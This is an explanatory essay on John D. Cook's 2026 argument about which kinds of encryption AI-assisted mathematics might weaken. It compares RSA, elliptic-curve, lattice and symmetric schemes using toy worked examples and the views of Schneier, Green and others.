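# John D. Cook on which kinds of encryption AI could weaken

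## What does Cook's essay claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Cryptography keeps messages secret and confirms who sent them. Modern cryptography relies on mathematics for both, so that an attacker without the key faces a calculation too long for anyone to finish. But for nearly all the schemes in daily use, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Someone may still find one, and AI systems that produce new mathematics have made that old worry more pressing.

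In *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026), the applied mathematician John D. Cook sorted the main kinds of encryption by how much a mathematical discovery could weaken them. The essay, which he posted on his blog on 28 November 2026, is a few hundred words long and contains no formulas. By his own account, Cook took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Texas and did postdoctoral work at Vanderbilt, researching mainly nonlinear partial differential equations, then left academia to develop software. He later worked as a statistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center and now consults on applied mathematics and statistics. The career he describes includes no code-breaking research, so the essay is best read as the opinion of a well-informed mathematician outside the field. When he wrote it, rumours were circulating that AI labs had secret code-breaking results. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's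 quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, says the Guardian reported those rumours the day Cook posted his essay.

### The building blocks

Cook sorts cryptographic primitives, the basic parts from which engineers build secure systems. Even one visit to a website uses several. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* gives the example of a browser that uses a digital signature scheme to check that it has reached the genuine site, then encrypts traffic with a symmetric cipher. A flaw in either part can be enough for an attacker, even if the other is strong.

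In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt messages. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the usual example. Symmetric encryption is fast, but two strangers, such as a shopper and an online shop, must first agree on a key while other people listen in.

In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key and keeps a matching private one. The keys are linked by a calculation that is easy to do but, cryptographers hope, infeasible to reverse. RSA relies on multiplication, since multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product gets very hard as they grow. Diffie-Hellman key exchange uses powers and remainders instead. For example, 3 to the fourth power is 81, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. Someone who sees only the 3, 17 and 13 has to find the exponent, 4. This is the discrete logarithm problem. Trying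 every exponent works quickly with 17, but for a well-chosen 600-digit prime, no published method for ordinary computers finishes in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) uses points on a curve instead of remainders, which allows much shorter keys. Lattice schemes rely on the difficulty of finding very short vectors in a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, all of these depend on the unproven assumption that some operations are easier to do than to undo.

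A hash function needs no key. It turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. Nobody should be able to recover the data from the value, or to find two different inputs with the same value, called a collision. Signature schemes usually sign a document's hash instead of the document, so a forger who could produce collisions at will could move a signature from one contract to another.

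Cryptographers use bits of security to compare such different things. A scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^b operations. AES with a 128-bit key has about 128 bits of security, because the best known attack takes about as many operations as trying every key. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all, and each further bit would double the time. Key length and bits of security can differ widely. A 2,048-bit RSA key has only about 112 bits of security, because mathematicians long ago found ways of factoring that are far faster than trial and error.

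Because that definition uses the words "best known", the rating depends on the state of human knowledge as much as on the scheme itself. It can drop suddenly even if no software changes.

### The five claims

Cook starts from rumours that AI labs are withholding cryptography results too dangerous to publish. AI-assisted proofs had recently appeared in many areas of mathematics, but cryptography was conspicuously absent. He counts this absence as some evidence for the rumours, though not proof.

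He linked the word "evidence" to an older post, in which Cook (2011) criticized the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is excellent evidence that the bird is extinct. It isn't proof, though. Scientists knew the coelacanth only from fossils until a fisherman caught one in 1938. The post adds that if a researcher finds a feature in none of N cases, the plausible range for its true frequency shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For a feature found in, say, 40% of cases, the range shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N.

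Applied directly, the dodo argument would suggest that no code-breaking results have been published because there are none. The gap suggests hidden results only if the reader already expects that labs so productive elsewhere would have had something to show in cryptography too. How much the silence should change a reader's mind depends on how likely it would be without a secret break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that a lab has a secret break, and thinks a lab with one would keep quiet 90% of the time, while a lab without one would have nothing to announce 50% of the time. The silence then raises the suspicion to about 17%. There are too few labs to observe for a reader to do much better than that.

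The gap Cook noticed can only be in the recent lists of proofs, because Anthropic had described AI-found attacks in July, including one on a signature scheme called HAWK.

He next writes that it is well known that RSA and the discrete-logarithm schemes will break "if and when" someone builds a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, which means one large and reliable enough to attack real keys. Such a machine would run quantum algorithms, which exploit the physics of very small systems. These algorithms help enormously on some problems, including factoring and discrete logarithms, and hardly at all on others. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) note that a quantum computer could solve both factoring and the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem in polynomial time. The running time would grow only like a fixed power of the key length, so users could not protect themselves by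 moving to somewhat longer keys.

Cook means the "if" seriously. In a March post, *Quantum Y2K* (2026), he said he was sceptical that quantum computing would ever become practical. He wrote that existing machines could not factor even 21 without cheating, which means leaving out circuitry that their operators know in advance they will not need. He still wanted everyone to prepare, partly because some people expect quantum computers to go from factoring two-digit numbers to factoring numbers with thousands of digits, with little in between.

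In November, Cook worries less about quantum computers than about someone discovering "radically more efficient classical algorithms", meaning algorithms for ordinary computers, that break public-key cryptography. He raises this as a question and does not estimate its likelihood. A classical break would be the worse surprise, because the attacker would not have to wait for new hardware.

Cook's rule for sorting the primitives comes from Ian Cassels, who described cryptography as a mixture of mathematics and muddle. RSA and ECC have a lot of orderly mathematical structure, which someone could exploit with a quantum computer "or possibly" with a new theorem. AES and SHA-256 have a high ratio of muddle to mathematics, and "few people believe" that quantum computers or mathematical breakthroughs threaten them. "Few people believe" is weaker than it looks, because it describes what most people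 think and allows for dissenters. No one can measure a ratio of muddle to mathematics, either. The ratio is a way of talking about designs, and whether it predicts anything about attacks is a separate question.

Lattice schemes, the main kind of post-quantum cryptography, are an awkward case for the sorting. Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers but are designed to withstand attacks by quantum ones. Cook observes that lattice schemes also have a lot of mathematical structure. He reports that they are generally believed to be immune to attack by quantum computers, but says he does not see why they should be immune to new mathematics.

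Strictly, that is an argument from the lack of a reason, and he predicts nothing. But it does distinguish two kinds of safety that the label "post-quantum" tends to blur. A scheme may resist every known quantum algorithm and still fall to one, quantum or classical, that nobody has thought of. Cook had mentioned a precedent in his March post. SIKE, a candidate in the US standards agency NIST's competition to choose post-quantum schemes, fell to an attack that took an hour of computing on a laptop. SIKE was not a lattice scheme, so its failure is only weak evidence about lattices in particular, but it had advanced far in the competition before anybody noticed the weakness.

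Cook's last claim is a reason to doubt the rumours. He allows that a big AI lab may have found a way to break public-key cryptography and kept quiet, but says this "might not be the case", because proving a widely believed theorem does not break encryption. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. A code-breaker whose method relied on it could always have assumed it was true and run the program, which would have recovered keys or failed to regardless of whether there was a proof. He argues that an attack takes a new idea, and that confirming an old one does not supply it. He grants that AI "may very well" help someone find such an idea, but thinks this demands more creativity than settling conjectures does.

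Cook's argument about what was likely on 28 November is reasonable enough, but its conclusion was out of date within a week. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and that they were withholding their methods.

### When does a faster attack amount to a break?

Cook attaches no probabilities or dates to the discoveries he imagines, and he does not say whether RSA, elliptic-curve or lattice-based public-key schemes would be broken first. AES looks safer, but it could not replace broken public-key schemes, because it cannot by itself let strangers agree on a key.

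The most important number missing from Cook's essay is how much faster an attack must be to count as "radically more efficient." A 2,048-bit RSA key has 112 bits of security. An attack that cut this to 100 bits would be about four thousand times faster than any known attack, but breaking the key would still take far too much computation. An attack that cut it to 50 bits would take about two weeks on a machine doing a billion operations a second. Cook's wording could cover either attack, but only the second is a practical break, meaning an attack that someone has the resources to carry out on a scheme as deployed.

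A reader must also know that theorists usually express the amount of computation a method needs as a formula in n, the size of the problem, and compare methods by what happens as n becomes very large. People who read mathematics papers in a hurry can miss that these asymptotic results may not show how the methods perform at the sizes people use.

An invented example shows how badly the two can come apart. Suppose that the best known attack on some scheme costs 2^n steps, and that a new paper presents one costing 2^((log2 n)^3). Here log2 n is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n, so it is 8 when n is 256. For large n the new formula grows far more slowly, and a headline writer could fairly call the method exponentially faster. The costs at particular sizes look like this:

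| n | Old method, 2^n | New method, 2^((log2 n)^3) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^16 | 2^64 |
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^1000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 | 2^1728 |

If the scheme uses n = 256, the new, "faster" method needs 2^512 steps and the old one needs 2^256, so the new method is slower by a factor of 2^256, a 78-digit number. At n = 4,096, the new method is faster by an even larger factor, needing 2^1728 steps against 2^4096. The two methods need the same number of steps when n is a little below 1,000.

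The new method's advantage at n = 4,096 doesn't help the attacker, because 2^1728 steps are as impossible as 2^4096. Suppose a very well-funded attacker can run 2^80 steps. The new method stays within that limit only while n is below about 20, and at those sizes the old method needs at most about a million steps, which a phone could run. So the new method is never both feasible and useful. It would become dangerous only if someone improved it a great deal, for instance by reducing the exponent from the cube of log2 n to a small multiple of log2 n.

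Something very like this happened two days after the essay, when Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The number of operations it needs grows this slowly, at a rate theorists call quasi-polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who advise on advances in code-breaking, reviewed the algorithm in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG reports that, against NIST's lattice standards, it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations. The speed-up also applies as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more components of that size. CIRG still thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon,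 and treats it as an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break anything in use.

Practical breaks are also easy for an outsider to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this point in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), about the attacks that Anthropic had published in July. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone see whether it recovered keys and signed messages. A subtler result on AES offered only a speed-up, so a checker has to follow the reasoning about how much computation the attack takes. A computer-verified proof can help with this, but Green warns that its worth depends heavily on how its writers formulated the theorem, since a program can confirm every step without showing that the theorem is the one cryptographers care about.

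## Why would mathematical structure make a scheme easier to break?

Cook based his sorting on Ian Cassels's remark about mathematics and muddle, which ends with the warning that "without the muddle the mathematics can be used against you". Cassels, a British number theorist, worked on the Japanese naval code JN-25 at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre, during the Second World War. Japanese clerks replaced words with five-digit groups, then disguised the groups by adding digits from a second book. Every undisguised group was a multiple of three, so that a clerk could spot a garbled one. Codebreakers used the same pattern to check whether they had subtracted the right digits.

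After the war Cassels wrote textbooks on elliptic curves and on the geometry of numbers, which is largely the study of lattices, so he knew two of the structures on Cook's list well. Two days after Cook, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted the same remark in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, but neither of them gives a date or source for it. It is therefore hard to know whether these were Cassels's exact words or what kind of cipher he had in mind.

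### What order gives an attacker

An attacker can do better than trying every key only if the scheme has some regularity that lets one calculation replace many guesses. Suppose a cipher only added up selected bits of the key and the message. An attacker who knew the message would then get a simple equation in the key bits from each bit of output, and with 128 independent equations, a laptop could find a 128-bit key in a fraction of a second.

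In *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) describes what designers do to prevent this. They make the function nonlinear, so that the equations are no longer simple, and they spread the influence of each input bit widely over the output. "Muddle" can't be defined much more precisely than that. It is also easy to produce. Barak writes that "you can't throw a rock without hitting a one-way function", meaning a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A function built from enough simple operations, without special properties such as linearity, will usually be hard to reverse.

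Designers of symmetric ciphers can use as much scrambling as they like, because the receiver has the same key as the sender. In DES, the predecessor of AES, the scrambling step inside each round doesn't even have to be reversible. Ross Anderson (2020) explains in *Cryptography*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that the layout around that step makes the whole cipher reversible.

Public-key designers have less freedom. The private key has to undo what the public key did, so the two must be related in a way that outsiders cannot work out. A toy version of RSA uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is 33 and the exponent 3. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4^3 = 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The private exponent is 7, and 31^7 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Raising a number to the 3rd power and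 then to the 7th is the same as raising it to the 21st, and 21 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). A theorem of Fermat's implies that this power always leaves the starting number as the remainder. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the private exponent.

The structure that makes decryption possible also shows up in the encrypted messages. With the same key, 2 encrypts to 8 and 4 encrypts to 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 and taking the remainder gives 17, which is the encryption of the message 8. An outsider can therefore produce the encryption of 2 × 4 without knowing either message. Anderson warns that RSA is unsafe on its own, partly for this reason, and says that real software first mixes the message with random data and the output of a hash function.

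RSA as people use it is therefore a mixture of mathematics and muddle, much as Cassels described. But the muddle, which is the padding, would not protect a message from someone who learned to factor the public number. That person could work out the private key and remove the padding as easily as the intended reader does.

### Could public-key encryption do without structure?

Nobody has proved that two people need mathematical structure to agree on a secret over a public channel. In 1974, as a student at Berkeley, Ralph Merkle devised a scheme that needs only a scrambling function. Alice picks a million secret numbers at random from a range of a trillion, scrambles each one and publishes the results. Bob scrambles random numbers from the same range until one of his results matches an entry on her list, which takes him about a million tries. He tells her which entry matched, and they then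 share a secret number. An eavesdropper sees only the scrambled version and has to try about half a trillion numbers to find the secret.

The attacker's work grows only as the square of Alice and Bob's. To force an attacker to take 2^128 steps, they would each need about 2^64, which is nearly six hundred years at a billion steps a second. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich studied schemes that treat the muddled function as a sealed box, which everyone can run but nobody can look inside. They showed that if Alice and Bob run it n times, an eavesdropper needs at most about n^6 runs to break the scheme. Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody lowered that to about n^2 in 2009, which matches Merkle's scheme, so no scheme of this kind can do much better. A scheme that used the function's inner workings might escape the limit, but Barak says it is unknown whether one exists.

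Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes several worlds we might live in. In one, called Minicrypt, secure symmetric encryption is possible but public-key encryption is not. A bank could still encrypt messages to a branch if a courier had delivered the key, but a shopper and an online shop that had never met could not agree on a key in public. Digital signatures would still be possible, because designers can build them from a hash function alone. In the simplest version, the signer publishes the hashes of a set of secret values and later reveals some of those values, depending on the message. Each key can sign only one message, and the more practical versions are still bulky. But hash-based signatures are an exception to the rule that public-key schemes need structure, and Cook's essay leaves them out.

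Barak thinks there is very strong evidence for symmetric encryption, since there are so many different candidates for one-way functions. The evidence against Minicrypt is thinner. He counts only two well-studied families of public-key encryption, one based on factoring and discrete logarithms and the other on lattices and error-correcting codes. To show how much the field's confidence owes to luck, he imagines that a mathematician called Dieter Chor had found a fast way to factor and to compute discrete logarithms in December 1977, months after RSA became public. Researchers might then have decided that public-key encryption had always been too good to be true, and distrusted every later proposal. (The name is a play on Peter Shor, who found the quantum algorithm that does both.)

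In July, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Matthew Green said he thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it undermines all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt. His reason was that the world is in the middle of replacing RSA and elliptic curves and is still considering new schemes such as HAWK.

### Structured schemes that fell

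In 1978 Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key scheme based on the knapsack problem, where the task is to find which weights in a list add up to a given total. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for an arbitrary long list. But the owner of the private key has to be able to do it, so Merkle and Hellman started with an easy list, in which each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, and disguised it. With the weights 2, 3, 7 and 14 and a total of 17, the 14 must be included, because the others add up to only 12, and that leaves the 3. Adi Shamir broke the basic scheme within about five years, and several variants were also broken. The weakness was in the special lists that made decryption possible, and the general knapsack problem is still as hard as it was.

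In 2013, researchers found faster algorithms for the discrete logarithm problem in some finite fields. A finite field is a finite number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Its characteristic is how many 1s must be added together to get 0. The characteristic is 17 for remainders on division by 17, and hundreds of digits long for the primes used in Diffie-Hellman. In a field of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, addition needs no carrying, which allows fast hardware. The new algorithms work in fields of small characteristic, and their running time is quasi-polynomial, the same slow kind of growth as in Anthropic's lattice algorithm. They also helped in practice. The largest field of small characteristic in which anyone had computed discrete logarithms went from 923 bits in 2012 to 9,234 bits in early 2014. Cryptographers abandoned schemes that depended on those fields,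 but ordinary Diffie-Hellman with a large prime was not affected.

SIKE, the post-quantum candidate that was broken with an hour of computing in 2022, was a version of a 2011 key exchange called SIDH. In SIDH, two people each take a secret route from one elliptic curve to another. To arrive at the same shared secret, each must publish where their route ended and some extra information about the route. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to recover the secret from this extra information. No one had connected the theorem to SIDH until 2022. The attack doesn't work on related schemes that publish no such information, including one from 2006.

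All of this fits Cassels's remark, but it is limited evidence that structure makes a scheme easier to break. Every practical public-key encryption scheme has structure, so the broken ones do too, as do those that have survived. Robert McEliece published a scheme in the same year as the knapsack, based on an error-correcting code with hidden structure, and its original design has not been broken. Neither has RSA, which is a year older.

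In each of these failures, designers took a problem that looked hard and added structure to make decryption possible, speed up arithmetic, or let two people reach the same secret. The attack worked only where that added structure was present. This suggests that structure is a better guide when comparing two versions of the same problem than when comparing different problems, such as factoring and lattices. It is also a reason to look closely at structured lattices, since Barak notes that the most practical lattice schemes are also the more structured ones.

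### Where the test gives out

Designs with little mathematical structure can also be broken. The hash functions MD4, MD5 and SHA-1 have very little, and researchers had produced collisions in all three by 2017.

Structure can also help the defender by making a security proof possible. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai used the structure of lattices to show that, for certain lattice problems, anyone who could solve randomly chosen cases could also solve the worst cases of a related problem. This matters because keys are random, and a problem with very hard worst cases can still be easy in nearly all cases. Nobody has a comparable result for AES, which people trust because decades of attacks have failed. Ajtai's proof is conditional, since the worst cases might also turn out to be easy, and it provides little evidence about the security of the exact key sizes in use.

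A theory of which problems are hard would settle much of this. Barak sketches one that sounds a lot like Cassels, in which we presume that a problem is hard unless it has a structural reason to be easy. But he says he knows of no clean version that avoids labelling as hard some problems that a clever algorithm can solve. The difficulty is recognising the relevant structure before someone exploits it. In SIDH, that structure was public for eleven years before someone used it to break the scheme.

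The amount of scrutiny a scheme has had therefore matters, and the most orderly problems tend to get the most. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the Signal messaging app, used this to argue that factoring is unlikely to become easy suddenly, in a comment that Schneier quotes. Marlinspike, who says he is not a mathematician, suspects that language models get new results partly by connecting specialties that no single person knows. He argues that factoring is so famous and so simple to state that someone in a distant field would probably already have noticed a useful connection. SIDH had a much smaller audience, and the connection that eventually broke it had gone unnoticed. The argument is plausible, but it covers only one way of finding an attack.

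### Schneier's ranking

Schneier, who said he had no inside knowledge, agrees with Cook that public-key schemes are more vulnerable than symmetric ciphers and hash functions, and for the same reason. He also ranks the public-key schemes against one another, which Cook does not. The table shows how vulnerable each man thinks the schemes are to new mathematics, leaving quantum computers aside.

| Kind of scheme | Cook, 28 November | Schneier, 30 November |
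|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ciphers and hash functions | Least exposed | Least exposed |
| RSA and Diffie-Hellman | Exposed, no rank given | Hardest public-key targets |
| Elliptic curves | Exposed, no rank given | Somewhere in the middle |
| Lattices | Exposed, no rank given | Easiest targets |

Schneier's reason for the lower three rows of his column is age, not the ratio of mathematics to muddle. People have studied factoring and discrete logarithms for much longer than the security of lattice schemes. RSA and Diffie-Hellman date from the 1970s, elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985, and the modern work on lattice schemes from Ajtai's 1996 paper.

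Years are a rough measure of effort, however, and Schneier had publicised a better one six weeks earlier. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort*, reported on a project in which Green had AI models go through roughly sixteen thousand papers and estimate how many years of research had gone into attacking each public-key problem. By that count, lattices have recently overtaken elliptic curves. If published effort makes a scheme trustworthy, the gap between Schneier's bottom two rows shrinks or even reverses. The estimate is far from complete, as he pointed out, because it misses unpublished failed attempts and intelligence agencies' secret work. More of that secret work may well have gone into the older schemes, which agencies have had longer to attack.

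Schneier's order also puts lattice schemes, the main post-quantum type, at the bottom. If he is right, a company that moves from elliptic curves to lattices alone becomes less exposed to future quantum computers but more exposed to new mathematics.

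## How exposed are RSA and elliptic curves to a better classical algorithm?

Much of the internet's public-key cryptography still uses RSA and elliptic curves. Cryptographers have long known how much computation the best public attacks on them require, so we can put rough numbers on Cook's phrase "radically more efficient". The numbers differ considerably between the two systems because attackers have found more to exploit in whole numbers than in points on a curve.

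### What factoring gives away

A toy RSA key slightly larger than the earlier one uses the primes 61 and 53. The public key consists of their product, 3,233, and the exponent 17. The message 65 encrypts to 2,790, and the private exponent, 2,753, decrypts it back to 65.

The private exponent, 2,753, comes from a number the user keeps secret, (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3,120. Multiplying the private exponent by 17 must give one more than a multiple of 3,120, and 17 × 2,753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3,120 + 1. Anyone who knows 17 and 3,120 can find 2,753 with Euclid's method for common divisors, which takes three divisions here and a fraction of a second for a real key. Anyone who can factor 3,233 into 61 and 53 can therefore calculate 3,120 and then the private key.

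Finding 3,120 directly is no easier than factoring 3,233, because anyone who knows 3,120 can easily work out the two primes. They subtract it from 3,233 and add 1 to get 114, the sum of the primes, then use school algebra to find 61 and 53 from their sum and product. But nobody has proved that an attacker needs the private key to read a message, so a new attack on RSA might not be a factoring method.

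Dividing 3,233 by each prime in turn finds the factor 53 on the sixteenth try. This method is hopeless for a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 digits. Faster methods build on Fermat's observation that writing a number as a difference of two squares can reveal its factors. For example, 3,233 is 57² − 4², so it equals (57 − 4) × (57 + 4), or 53 × 61. Such squares are too hard to find by luck when the number is long. The number field sieve, the best published method for long numbers, collects a huge set of numbers whose prime factors are all small. It then multiplies some of them together to make two squares whose difference is a multiple of n, the number to factor, which usually yields a factor.

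The running time is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. Theorists call this subexponential, because it grows more slowly than an exponential in the key length but faster than any fixed power of it. For a 2,048-bit key the formula gives about 2^117 steps. It is only a guide, since it omits a correction that matters at real sizes, and NIST's rating of 112 bits is a little lower. Doubling the key to 4,096 bits raises the formula's answer to about 2^156, so users get much less than double the bits of security for a key twice as long.

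For years the largest RSA-type number that anyone had publicly factored had 250 digits (829 bits). A team finished factoring it in February 2020, after about 2,700 core-years of computation, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. According to the formula, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take more than 200 billion times as much work.

According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number. That would be the current record unless the number had a special form, which can make it possible to factor much longer numbers. By the formula, factoring a 270-digit number takes six or seven times as much work as factoring the 250-digit number. Claude coordinated the computing capacity, and the method was not new.

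### Why curves can use shorter keys

An elliptic curve used in cryptography is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where x and y are remainders after division by a prime. With the prime 17, one solution is the point (5, 1), because 125 + 10 + 2 is 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 1² is also 1. Two points can be added to get another. On a drawn curve, the line through both points meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives the sum. The same algebra works with remainders. Doubling (5, 1) gives (6, 3), doubling again gives (3, 1), and a third doubling gives (13, 7), which is therefore 8 × (5, 1).

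Two people can use this to agree on a secret. Alice picks the number 4 and publishes 4 × (5, 1), which is (3, 1). Bob picks 2 and publishes 2 × (5, 1), which is (6, 3). Alice multiplies Bob's point by 4, Bob multiplies Alice's by 2, and both get the secret, (13, 7). An eavesdropper sees (5, 1) and (3, 1) and has to work out the 4. This is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which uses repeated addition where ordinary Diffie-Hellman uses repeated multiplication.

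The toy curve has 19 points, counting an extra one that serves as zero. Trying every multiple of (5, 1) could take 18 steps. A faster method is to write the unknown multiplier as 5a + b, list the multiples of (5, 1) from 0 to 4, and keep subtracting 5 × (5, 1) from the public point until the result is on the list. If the public point is (7, 6), one subtraction gives (3, 1), which is the fourth multiple, so the multiplier is 5 + 4 = 9. With this method, the number of steps grows as the square root of the number of points. A 256-bit curve has about 2^256 points, so an attack takes about 2^128 steps. A method that John Pollard published in 1978 takes about as many steps but doesn't require storing an impossibly long list.

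In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that no method can run much faster than square-root time if it treats the points only as labels to add and compare. A faster attack has to use some specific property of the curve. In the late 1990s Nigel Smart and others showed that the problem is easy on curves where the number of points equals the prime modulus, and standards exclude such curves.

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, an October 2026 survey, lists only these general methods for well-chosen curves. For ordinary discrete logarithms, it lists much faster methods related to the number field sieve. Those methods work because whole numbers split into small primes, and nobody has found a comparably useful way to split points on a curve. This counts against using the ratio of mathematics to muddle as a measure of risk, since elliptic curves involve far more advanced mathematics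 than multiplication does, yet attackers have found less in them to exploit.

The difference shows up in the key lengths that NIST treats as equally strong.

| Bits of security | RSA key, bits | Elliptic-curve key, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 2,048 | 224 |
| 128 | 3,072 | 256 |
| 192 | 7,680 | 384 |
| 256 | 15,360 | 512 |

Public attacks on curves have succeeded only at sizes much smaller than these. A cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles solved a 112-bit curve in 2009. The company Certicom set a 131-bit challenge in 1997 that should take about 2^65 steps to solve. The *Hall of Fame* on ecdlp.live, a site that tracks such attacks, still lists it as unsolved.

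Short elliptic-curve keys are secure only as long as the square-root attack remains the best one. If someone found a method for curves as good as the number field sieve is for factoring, a 256-bit curve would be far easier to break than a 2,048-bit RSA key, because it is so much smaller.

### What Shor's algorithm would change

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. For factoring, it uses the fact that when the powers of a number are divided by the number to be factored, the remainders repeat. Dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1 and then the same again, a cycle of length four. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Some starting numbers fail, but trying a few is usually enough. For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find,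 and only this step needs a quantum computer. A similar search for a repeating pattern solves discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves.

Because the running time is polynomial, doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies the work by only about eight in the simplest version. On an ordinary computer, going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits multiplies the work by roughly a trillion, according to the sieve formula.

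Against a quantum computer, elliptic curves also lose the advantage that justified their short keys. *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) cites an estimate of 2,043 logical qubits to break a 3,072-bit RSA key and an older estimate of 2,124 for curves, which the paper aims to lower. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit built from many physical qubits, and nobody has a machine of that size.

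### Is a classical breakthrough likely?

Past advances in factoring suggest how large a breakthrough would have to be to threaten RSA-2048. Before the number field sieve, the best method was the quadratic sieve of 1981, whose formula gives about 2^146 steps for a 2,048-bit key. The number field sieve, which grew out of a proposal that Pollard circulated in 1988, lowered that to 2^117, a reduction by a factor of several hundred million. Another reduction of that size would use up nearly all of RSA-2048's margin, taking the key from 112 bits of security to about 82. The very well-funded attacker imagined earlier, who could run 2^80 steps, would then be close to breaking a single key. No one has published an improvement that large in more than thirty years.

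Those thirty years are some evidence for Moxie Marlinspike's argument that factoring has few neglected connections left to find. He adds that people have studied the problem for centuries, and that for decades its importance to cryptography has given them a reason to look for shortcuts. But Pollard still found a new connection in 1988, when he brought in number systems from another branch of mathematics, even though the problem was already centuries old and just as easy to state, and RSA had been public for eleven years. The argument is weaker still for elliptic curves, which take a lot of training to understand, so a specialist in a distant field is much less likely to notice that a new result bears on them.

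The opposing case, in the September commentary from AI Frontiers, begins with the fact that nobody has proved a fast algorithm impossible, so someone could in principle find one tomorrow. That is true, but it was equally true in 1977, and it isn't enough to judge how likely such a discovery is. The stronger part of the case is about what AI changes.

AI can increase the effort spent looking for attacks, because models can follow up every dull lead that human researchers would skip. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, from which the commentary infers that there are only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred on any one post-quantum approach. Labs can also train models to find attacks. An attack either recovers the key or fails, so a lab can reward a model automatically, starting with weakened schemes and making them gradually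 harder.

For factoring, this kind of training could miss the most valuable ideas. The model would fail on every full-size key, so it would have to learn from small ones. Existing methods can already factor those, so a lab would have to reward speed. But the number field sieve is slower than the quadratic sieve on numbers below about 100 digits, so a training programme that rewarded speed on short numbers could well have discarded it. A model that reasons about how running time grows with the size of the number might avoid this mistake.

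AI Frontiers gives one example that should worry anyone who trusts an encryption scheme because it is old. McEliece's error-correcting scheme is almost as old as RSA. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged AI assistance published an attack on it that nobody had found in nearly fifty years of study. Preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds, though those thresholds are so high that an attack can fall below them and still be impractical.

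Cryptographers who have thought about this for much longer than Cook also disagree with each other. *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes Matthew Green's October posts as rather pessimistic, since Green thought AI might vastly outperform people at breaking both public-key and symmetric schemes. Schneier was more optimistic because cryptographers tend to over-engineer. For RSA, that safety margin comes from key length, and many users have chosen 2,048 bits instead of 3,072 or 4,096. Elliptic-curve users have mostly settled on 256 bits, although standards have offered 384 and 521 since 2000.

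### What AI has done in public

Little published AI work on factoring bears on real keys. In November, Google DeepMind researchers said that AI agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems, according to Newsroom America. More than a decade ago, NIST stopped approving keys that short for new signatures. *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), an America 2.0 page that checks rumours of a break, reported that as of 28 November no lab had published a factoring algorithm and nobody had shown a break of a real-size key.

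The best-known result on elliptic curves made them look safer. The curves that NIST published in 2000 have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where b came from hashing a number called a seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them. Critics suspected that it might know of a rare family of weak curves and have tried different seeds until one produced such a curve. Jerry Solinas of the NSA remembered hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, but he had forgotten the exact words, and searches for the phrase failed.

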